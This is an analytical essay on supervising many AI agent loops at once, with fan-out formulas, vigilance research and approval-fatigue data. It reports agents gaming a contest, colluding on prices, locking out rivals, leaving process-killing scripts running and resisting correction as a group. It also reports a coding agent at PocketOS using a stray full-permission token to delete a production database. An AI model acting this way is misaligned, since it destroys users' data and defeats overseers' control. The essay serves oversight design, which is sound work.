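A truce isn't necessarily good for the overseer. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents eventually abandoned their own instructions, so the agents had made a decision that belonged to whoever assigned the work.

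Anthropic designed this experiment to produce a conflict, so it can't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, although the company says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment. An orchestrator can avoid the problem by giving its subagents compatible tasks, but it has less control over a scheduled job that a colleague set up months ago.

In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. The games were all bad, and making one agent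 the chief executive, which assigned work to the others, made little difference. An orchestrator therefore doesn't guarantee coordination.

A group can also fail to use something that one member knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, as in a hiring decision. The facts all four agents shared favored the wrong option, and individual agents held the facts that should have changed the decision. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An overseer who read only the final decision would see that the agents agreed, but not that they had missed an important fact.

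But agents can also trust each other too much. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. An orchestrator that relies on its subagents' reports is in a similar position, which is a reason to take the warnings on returned work seriously.

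Cooperation worked better when the agents didn't depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities and share their findings on a forum. One agent could miss a bug without spoiling another's search. The agents, running Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were outside the directories the separate agents had searched. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

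### How faults accumulate

Even loops that never interfere with each other are riskier together than alone. Suppose each of the maintenance agent's seven loops has a 2 percent chance of a serious fault in any given hour (an illustrative figure). If p is the chance that one loop has a fault, the chance that it has none is 1 − p. If n loops are independent, the chance that none of them has a fault is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one fault is

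1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of seven loops independently has a 2 percent chance of a fault in any hour, the chance of at least one fault in the group is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13 percent, per hour and 68 percent over an eight-hour day. To keep the group's hourly chance to 2 percent, each loop's rate would have to fall to about 0.29 percent. An overseer could test one loop, reasonably decide that it is reliable enough, and still have an unreliable group.

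The formula assumes that faults in different loops are independent, which is rarely true of loops in the same agent. By default, a user-defined subagent in Claude Code runs on the same model and loads the same project instructions as the conversation that started it. If those instructions give the wrong name for the production server, every loop that reads them can make the same mistake.

Anthropic's agents often behaved very similarly. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, which might have caused little trouble if only one agent had done it. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted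 117.

The table compares three ways the seven loops could fail. Each loop has a 2 percent chance of a fault in all three cases, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Source of the faults | Chance of at least one fault | Chance that all seven loops fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate causes | 13.2% | About 1 in 800 billion |
| Half of each loop's risk comes from a shared cause | 7.8% | About 1% |
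| One shared cause | 2% | 2% |

A shared cause of faults lowers the chance that at least one loop fails in a given hour, but greatly raises the chance that they all fail at once. The 13 percent figure is close to the worst case for at least one fault, since that chance can't exceed seven times 2 percent, or 14 percent, however the loops depend on each other. But the formula is a poor guide to how many loops will fail together. An overseer who finds a fault in one loop should check whether the others have made the same mistake before treating it as isolated.

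Shared causes also make one loop less useful as a check on another, because both may overlook the same thing. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they monitor, ideally one from a different family. That should make shared mistakes less likely, though different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same wrong instructions.

Cutting off communication doesn't make loops independent either. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, and the agents quickly colluded when they had a private channel. When the company removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Coding agents that share a repository can also affect each other without exchanging messages. And the formula counts only faults within individual loops, so it would miss the updater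 and the test watcher undoing each other's work.

### How a stray credential widened a task

A loop may be able to do more than its permission settings allow if it can find a more powerful credential. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database this way on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is separate from the system customers use. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

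To do this, it looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also allowed every other operation on the account. A single call took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

Crane wrote his account during the outage and blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway confirms the central facts. Railway's own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), reproduces the same command. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the agent had a token with full permissions and had used an old interface without the company's usual delay on deletions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups. It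 also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact. The rules are more informative. The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked, but such an instruction doesn't stop a call to a hosting provider. Crane concludes that the limits have to be built into the tokens and the services that accept them.

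The PocketOS incident involved only one agent, but the exposure would have been worse with several loops. If a token like this were in the maintenance agent's shared workspace, any of the seven loops that could read files and run commands could use it, however narrow that loop's task. Auto mode is meant to block agents from searching for such tokens. Anthropic's incident log includes a case where an agent met an authentication error and started looking through configuration files for other tokens. But at PocketOS, a token that could only manage domains would have been harmless even if the agent's search had gone unnoticed. If each loop had its own token, the overseer could also tell which loop had acted and cut it off without disabling the others.

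### Stopping several loops

No overseer could have interrupted a nine-second deletion. In a slower failure, stopping the agents can limit the damage, but ending the visible session may not be enough. The fighting agents in Anthropic's experiment had left scripts running that killed other processes. Such scripts can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, especially on another machine, so the overseer has to find and end the programs an agent started as well as the agent.

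A stopped subagent may also start again. In Claude Code, an orchestrator that stopped a subagent can later resume it, with its full history, by sending it a message. If the user stopped the subagent, Claude Code refuses such messages and notifies the orchestrator that the subagent was cancelled. The orchestrator could still give the same task to a new subagent, because Claude Code limits how many run at once but not how many start over a session. Stopping the orchestrator before its subagents is therefore better. In Codex, the user can ask the main agent to stop a subagent but must rely on the main agent to do it. Anderson also cites research showing that agents that accept correction individually can resist it as a group.

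An overseer who stops the maintenance agent's updater during a bad run also has to pause its schedule and stop the system from picking up new events, at least until someone has found the cause. Otherwise, the schedule will start the updater again the next night with the same instructions and memory, and any events that have arrived in the meantime may start other runs.

Revoking a credential works even on processes nobody has found. But it can't recall a request that another service has already accepted, and it may not affect credentials or accounts that the agent created with the old one. If several loops share the credential, revoking it interrupts all of them, including any that were working properly.

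That can leave a lot of half-finished work. For example, the updater might have upgraded two of five servers, or a subagent might have emailed half of a customer list. Someone then has to complete or reverse each job, and restarting the email job would send some customers the same email twice. Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial if it reaches its turn limit, and Codex records an error when a worker in a batch job exits without reporting a result. Neither shows what the agent changed before it stopped, so the system needs to log each completed step somewhere the agent can't alter.

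The maintenance agent's overseer would normally pause the schedule and event triggers, stop the orchestrator and then the other loops, and look for programs they left running. The overseer would revoke their credentials last, since some jobs may need those credentials to reach a safe stopping point. If a loop is deleting data or following hostile instructions, the overseer should revoke its credentials first, even though this makes the clean-up harder. A person can then do the clean-up with a new credential that covers only the repair.

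## How many loops one person can supervise

An overseer can stop a bad run only after noticing it, and someone who supervises more loops looks at each one less often. Researchers studied this problem in the 2000s, when engineers hoped to let one person control several robots or uncrewed aircraft. They used the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one person can supervise before performance falls. Their reasoning applies to decision loops better than their numbers do.

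### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed fan-out as a measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) developed it in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Fan-out depends on *neglect time* (NT), which is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably without the operator's attention, and *interaction time* (IT), which is how long the operator then needs to get it ready to run alone again.

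Suppose an operator has just finished with one robot. Before it needs help again, the operator has NT minutes for the others, which is enough to attend to NT / IT of them. Counting the first robot as well,

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a coding subagent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. The overseer spends 4 minutes on each of the six subagents in turn and returns to the first just as its 20 minutes run out.

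Six is an upper limit for identical loops, because this schedule has no slack. When loops differ, it is easier to add up the share of the overseer's time that each one takes, IT / (NT + IT). The total can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose each of the maintenance agent's four coding subagents takes 4 minutes in every 24, or about 17 percent, the orchestrator takes 10 percent, and the test watcher and the updater take 5 percent each. The total is about 87 percent (again illustrative), so the overseer can supervise all seven loops, but couldn't supervise seven coding subagents.

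Neglect time depends on what a loop can do. A loop that could delete a production database in nine seconds, as the agent at PocketOS did, has almost no safe neglect time. Removing the credential that allows the deletion would increase fan-out more than a faster overseer would, because the worst remaining mistakes could safely go uncorrected for 20 minutes.

### Adding waiting time

Real loops don't ask for help on a schedule. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT). A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because the operator needs a moment to remember what this one was doing, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. The formula becomes

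fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Adding 6 minutes of waiting to the 4 minutes of interaction reduces the fan-out from 6 to 20 / 10 + 1 = 3. That is fewer than the maintenance agent's four coding subagents, even without its other three loops.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of uncrewed aircraft, including waiting time lowered the estimated number of aircraft one operator could supervise by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. In a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, most of the queueing should have disappeared, but the loss of awareness alone still reduced capacity by 36 percent. Many agent products are moving towards this kind of supervision, where a person steps in only for exceptions.

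Queueing alone can produce a six-minute wait. The table uses a standard model of one repairer looking after several machines. On average, each loop works for 20 minutes and needs 4 minutes of attention, but both times vary randomly. All figures are illustrative.

| Loops | Share of time the overseer is busy | Average wait for attention | Share of time each loop is working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
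| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 78% |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 75% |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 72% |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 67% |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 58% |

The simple formula allows six loops, but each would then wait nearly 6 minutes for the overseer. If queueing is the only problem, one person can supervise about four loops. The wait with four is 2.6 minutes, and putting that into the formula gives a fan-out of almost exactly 4. Using the six-loop wait instead gives a fan-out of about 3, which is too pessimistic because the wait shrinks when there are fewer loops. An overseer who also loses track of what the loops are doing would manage fewer than four.

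The formula counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of the operator's attention. This makes sense for an aircraft, which burns fuel while it waits and may miss its target, but less so for a coding agent, which simply stops at an approval gate. The overseer in the table could get more total work from eight loops than from four, even though each of the eight would be idle two fifths of the time. Waiting is dangerous mainly when a loop has gone wrong without sending a request, because it then keeps running, as an aircraft would.

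### Where operators' performance fell

The best-known experiment on this question is by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, while the operators redirected them to urgent new targets and handled other tasks. With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain compare this with studies of air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft did worse than those handling 10 or 11.

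They also measured how busy the operators were, and suggested that performance starts to fall significantly when a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. One possible explanation, from the queueing model, is that delays grow quickly as the overseer's spare time runs out. But people who supervised more missiles were also busier, so it is hard to tell whether the errors came from being busy or from having more things to remember.

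If the threshold holds for agents, the overseer of six coding subagents in the table is too busy at 81 percent, and so is the maintenance agent's overseer at 87 percent. With five coding subagents, the load would fall to 70 percent, which is about the limit. There is no reason to aim for the threshold, although people with too little to do can lose vigilance.

Operators can supervise fewer loops when they have to do more of the work themselves. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. These tasks interfered with each other, and the pilots performed better when an autopilot flew the aircraft or when sounds alerted them to system failures.

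Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) tested larger groups in *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*. Participants steered 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots through a disaster site and used the robots' cameras to look for victims. They did better with 8 robots than with 4, but worse with 12 than with 8, because the additional robots took attention away from the others. Workload rose with each increase in the number of robots, and performance per robot fell.

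Across these experiments, the limit ranges from a couple of aircraft to more than a dozen missiles. It depends mostly on how much work each machine requires of its operator, so there is no general number that applies to AI agents.

### How many agents people run now

Most people who use coding agents run only one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many Codex agents each user had working at once during the week before June 11, 2026. It counted only agents in separate threads whose work overlapped for more than 30 seconds. 67.4 percent of users with business accounts and 63.9 percent of those with personal accounts never had two agents working at once. Most of the others never had more than two.

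Only 10.7 percent of OpenAI's own staff kept to one agent all week, and 28.6 percent had five or more running at some point. These staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so Johnston and colleagues treat their behavior as a sign of where agent use may be heading rather than as typical.

These figures are weekly peaks, so someone who ran five agents for a minute counts the same as someone who ran five all day. Total running time better reflects the usual load. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, or roughly three agents running around the clock, up 88 percent from early April. Johnston and colleagues did not measure whether people with five agents missed more mistakes than people with one. Their data show how many agents people start, which may be more than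 they can supervise.

The fan-out formula may explain why most people run so few loops at once. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before control returns to the user. If reading the result and replying takes another 45 seconds, the fan-out is 2. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-minute turn followed by a 5-minute review would allow a fan-out of 10. But an agent can keep working after it goes wrong, so if it went wrong in the third minute of that turn, the neglect time was only three minutes.

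### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where nearly everyone supervises agents. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

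Park explains that the study calculates the ratio of six by adding up the hours of all subagents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assuming that every employee works 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore means 240 agent-hours a week per employee, not that the average employee watches six agents at once. If all those hours fell within working hours, an average of six agents would be running at any moment, but if they were spread evenly over the whole week, including nights and weekends, the average would be only 1.4.

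The agents also spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. At that rate, an employee would need five open sessions to keep one agent working on average. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. That seems right, but an idle agent costs little, and some of these sessions may have been waiting while their owner was away or had lost interest. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

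The study's estimates of reading time are more worrying for oversight. They show how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists 12 hours for marketing and communications; 26 for legal, policy and trust; 43 for finance and accounting; and 424 for engineering and research. The engineering figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week, and an engineer who set aside four hours a week for reading would get through about 1 percent of the agents' output.

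Nobody needs to read everything the agents write, because a lot of it no longer matters once the task is finished. A reading speed of 250 words a minute applies to ordinary prose, and code that someone has to understand takes longer. But when 99 percent of the text goes unread, what the engineer chooses to read matters more than how carefully they read it.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents, which includes writing instructions, reviewing plans and building monitoring dashboards. This work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure group. These figures are only approximate, since they count sessions rather than working hours and come from a model that classified 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Some employees built an agent to sort the requests from their other agents. That probably saves time, but it adds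 another decision loop and can hide an important request.

So far there is little sign that code quality has suffered. The study compared code written by agents with code the agents' users wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People later deleted or reverted both at similar rates. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but people can only revert faults they notice, and the comparison doesn't separate people who ran ten agents from people who ran one.

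### Why the vehicle results only partly apply

A screen showed the missile operators where each missile was and where it was going, but an agent's progress is harder to take in. To judge whether a subagent has fixed a bug properly, the overseer has to remember what the bug was, read the change and work out what else it might affect.

This changes the formula, because interaction time is no longer fixed. An aircraft that flies by itself for three hours may need no more attention afterwards than one that flew for 20 minutes. An agent that works for three hours produces more to review. Suppose getting back into a task takes s minutes, and each minute of agent work then takes r minutes to review. Interaction time is s + r × NT, so

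fan-out = NT / (s + r × NT) + 1.

In an illustrative case with s = 2 and r = 0.1, a subagent that works for 20 minutes needs 4 minutes of attention, and the fan-out is 6, as before. If the subagent can work for eight hours, the original formula gives a fan-out of 121, because it keeps interaction time at 4 minutes. The new formula gives about 10.6, because the subagent now needs 50 minutes of attention. The fan-out always stays below 1 / r + 1, which is 11 here, however long the subagent can work alone.

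More capable agents will therefore not remove the limit by working alone for longer. They might remove it if people trusted them enough to read less, which lowers r, but the overseer would then be checking less. Lowering r without losing oversight requires making the agents' work easier to check.

Vehicles in these models are also independent of each other, while the maintenance agent's loops share a codebase. Checking for conflicts between loops, such as the updater and the test watcher undoing each other's work, takes time that the formula doesn't include.

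Experimenters also knew the right answers, so they could count the targets operators hit or the victims they found, and see performance fall as the number of machines rose. An overseer of coding agents gets little such feedback. Someone who has taken on too many loops may feel more productive than ever, because finished work keeps arriving and nobody has found the mistakes yet.

I expect the general findings to transfer best: people lose track of machines they aren't attending to, waiting times grow quickly when the overseer has little spare time, and adding machines can eventually make the overall result worse.

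### When tests or a proof checker judge the work

Some projects have gone far beyond these limits by having software judge most of the results. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Without an orchestrator, each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged it into the shared code and started again. Over two weeks the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. An overseer who spent 4 minutes on each session would have needed about nine and a half hours every day.

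Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' surroundings instead, especially the tests. When he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake, he wrote a test for it. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to prevent this. Writing tests still takes human attention, but each test serves all 16 agents, whereas reading one agent's work helps only that agent.

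Tests also determined how many agents could do useful work. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was a single large test, so all the agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files while the agents' new compiler compiled a random few. When the kernel failed, the fault was in those few files, so different agents could work on different files.

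The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, can build Linux for three types of processor, and passes 99 percent of most test suites. The tests still missed a lot. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do with all optimisations turned off, and its own code is not as good as an expert's would be. For one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the agents couldn't make the output small enough, so the compiler uses GCC for that part. A test that only checks whether Linux starts would still pass. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, worries about programmers releasing software that no person has verified.

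In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), one researcher directed dozens of agents that proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This check is stricter than any set of tests. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on.

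*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run, in which a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering it. One lead agent and 999 helpers coordinated through a shared database and wrote about 2 billion tokens, the units of text that models produce. At the reading speed in Anthropic's workforce study, one person would need about 48 years of 40-hour weeks to read them.

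A fan-out of 1,000 is still misleading, because people had done much of the directing before the run began. Martin and colleagues gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. They don't show that 1,000 agents could have found a good set of milestones by themselves, or that one person could have directed them if the task had needed continual decisions.

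Lean also checks only whether a proof establishes the statement as written. If a definition is subtly wrong, the agents can prove something other than the intended theorem, and every check will pass. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is manageable, because the final statement is short and mathematicians can read it. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is longer than necessary either. It accepted both the first proof and the second, which was a seventh as long.

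A correct proof doesn't show that the agents behaved well while producing it. An agent could prove its lemma and also delete another agent's files or try to escape its sandbox. Martin and colleagues therefore ran each agent in a sandbox without internet access, had a model check every command and file edit before it ran, and had another monitor review the team's actions. One of Carlini's agents accidentally killed every shell on its machine, including the one it was running in, but it was inside a container, so the damage went no further.

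In both projects, software could judge the results, and the agents could do little harm outside their own environment. The same could be true of most of the 567 calls an hour that the maintenance agent's coding subagents make inside the workspace. If good tests cut the attention each subagent needs from 4 minutes to 1, the four together would take about 19 percent of the overseer's time instead of 67 (illustrative numbers). But tests can't determine whether a customer should receive a particular email, so the 3 irreversible calls an hour would need as much of the overseer's attention as before.

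## How attention declines when requests repeat

An overseer tends to give the hundredth approval request of the day a quicker look than the first. The fan-out formulas don't account for this, because they assume every minute of attention is equally useful. The maintenance agent's 3 irreversible calls an hour may therefore get less scrutiny than the overseer's schedule allows for.

The decline in attention that people often call fatigue includes at least four problems that psychologists study separately. Attention fades over a long watch, people miss rare events, they stop checking a machine that is usually right, and they stop noticing a prompt they have seen many times. Rest does not solve all of these, so a rested overseer who has seen 10,000 harmless requests may still approve the next one without reading it closely.

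### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and subjects had to notice when it occasionally jumped two steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

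Later experiments showed that people detect fewer signals when more harmless events go by each minute, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest in between. The maintenance agent makes 10 tool calls a minute, from seven loops with no common rhythm, so its log would be hard to watch for the same reasons.

Mackworth's result applies less well to approval gates, because an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas a blip soon disappears. The overseer will see the request but may miss what is wrong with it.

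### Rare dangers

In many vigilance experiments, observers remained just as able to tell signals from other events, but they needed more evidence before reporting a signal. They therefore caught fewer signals and raised fewer false alarms. The same shift occurs when targets are rare, even if people can look for as long as they like.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes experiments in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They searched one set of 2,000 images, 2 percent of which contained a target, and another set of a few hundred, half of which did. They missed targets significantly more often when targets were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original 2005 work by Wolfe and his colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent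 as the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and his colleagues asked radiologists to read a set of 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also added these 100 cases to the hospital's ordinary screening work over many months. In ordinary screening, only three or four women in a thousand have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the added cancers during screening, more than twice the rate when they read the cases as a set.

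Some of this shift is reasonable. When harmful requests are rare, a suspicious-looking one is more likely to be harmless, so a reviewer should want stronger evidence before refusing it. Suppose a share d of requests is harmful, approving a harmful one costs M, and refusing a harmless one costs F. The reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more than

(1 − d) / d × F / M

times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one.

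If one request in a thousand is harmful and both mistakes cost the same, this threshold is 999, and the reviewer should approve almost everything. But if approving a harmful request costs $50,000 and refusing a harmless one costs $10, the threshold is about 0.2, and the reviewer should approve only when the evidence clearly suggests the request is harmless. Reviewers see every day that harmful requests are rare, but may never have paid the $50,000, so they probably drift towards the first threshold.

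Preventing people from missing rare targets is hard. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. An approval button that stays grey for three seconds may therefore achieve little. Planted targets worked better in the paper's own experiments, but mainly when they resembled the real ones.

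### A machine that is usually right

People also check a machine less when it rarely fails. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they noticed the failures easily.

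Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Someone overseeing seven loops always has competing tasks. People also follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and a coding agent's report that its work is finished and the tests pass is a kind of advice.

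People can over-rely on an agent even when they check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which don't produce a visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but when they missed a defect, they had either never run the check that would have exposed it or misread the results. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. Telling them to pay more attention would probably not have helped much, because they didn't know which check was missing.

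### The same prompt again

*Habituation* is the decline in a person's scrutiny after many similar requests. The usual explanation is that people form a mental model of a request when they first see it, automatically compare later requests with that model, and respond less to those that match. This can happen even to someone who is wide awake and has nothing else to do.

Most early experiments on security warnings lasted a single session. In 2018, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. First, they scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes while showing them warnings on each day of a working week. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their mobile devices and received warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Over three weeks, they became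 much less likely to heed the warnings. The decline was slower when the warning's appearance kept changing, for example with a red background, a symbol or a jiggle.

In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), participants saw the same message many times in quick succession, and then its contents changed. Only 14 percent noticed immediately. People who oversee agents face a similar situation, because approval prompts keep the same box and buttons while the command inside changes. Randomly varying the prompt's design, for example with a red background, could make people look again, but it wouldn't show them which commands are dangerous.

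### One dangerous command per session

The 13.6 percent catch rate used earlier comes from an Anthropic experiment on how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

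The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 5 percent of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked. Counting a command as stopped if either the tester or the classifier refused it would raise the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

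Testers also refused dangerous commands less often in longer sessions, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this drop, but so could long monitoring or a growing expectation that every prompt is harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

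Seeing 50 harmless requests in a row is a poor reason for a reviewer to pay less attention. If 2 percent of an agent's requests were dangerous, there would still be a 36 percent chance that a run of 50 included none of them. Declining attention is also the smaller part of the problem. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the failures would still have happened if they had been spared the later prompts.

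The poor start may be partly because dangerous commands were so rare. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, and volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45 percent of the unsafe ones. Those volunteers had good reason to expect unsafe requests, and judging requests was their only task, though the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not in their own codebases, so they had little to lose. On a real project, they might have recognised a directory they couldn't afford to delete. But they might also have been in more of a hurry and have already seen months of similar prompts. The 13.6 percent may therefore not reflect how an engineer would treat a request to change a production server.

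Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. Clearly dangerous commands are probably among the easiest for a classifier to block. The catch rates also leave out how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands, and a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100 percent. Even so, somewhat more motivated testers would not close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

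### Reviewers of agent-written code

Longer-term evidence comes from people who review agents' code for real projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents.

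Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the least experienced group to 42.4 percent in the most experienced. Requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

These figures give more weight to people who did more reviews. When every reviewer counts equally, the average approval rate rose from 30.5 percent in the first half of a person's reviews to 36.6 percent in the second. Approval rates rose for 52 percent of reviewers and fell for 28 percent.

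The reviewers may have habituated, or they may have learned that the agents' code was good. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and the main agents all received updates during 2025, so better code could explain the rise in approval. But several of their checks make some explanations less likely. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and the reviewers didn't become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. A reviewer's own experience also predicted approval much better than the date did, whereas improvements to the agents should have shown up as an effect of the date.

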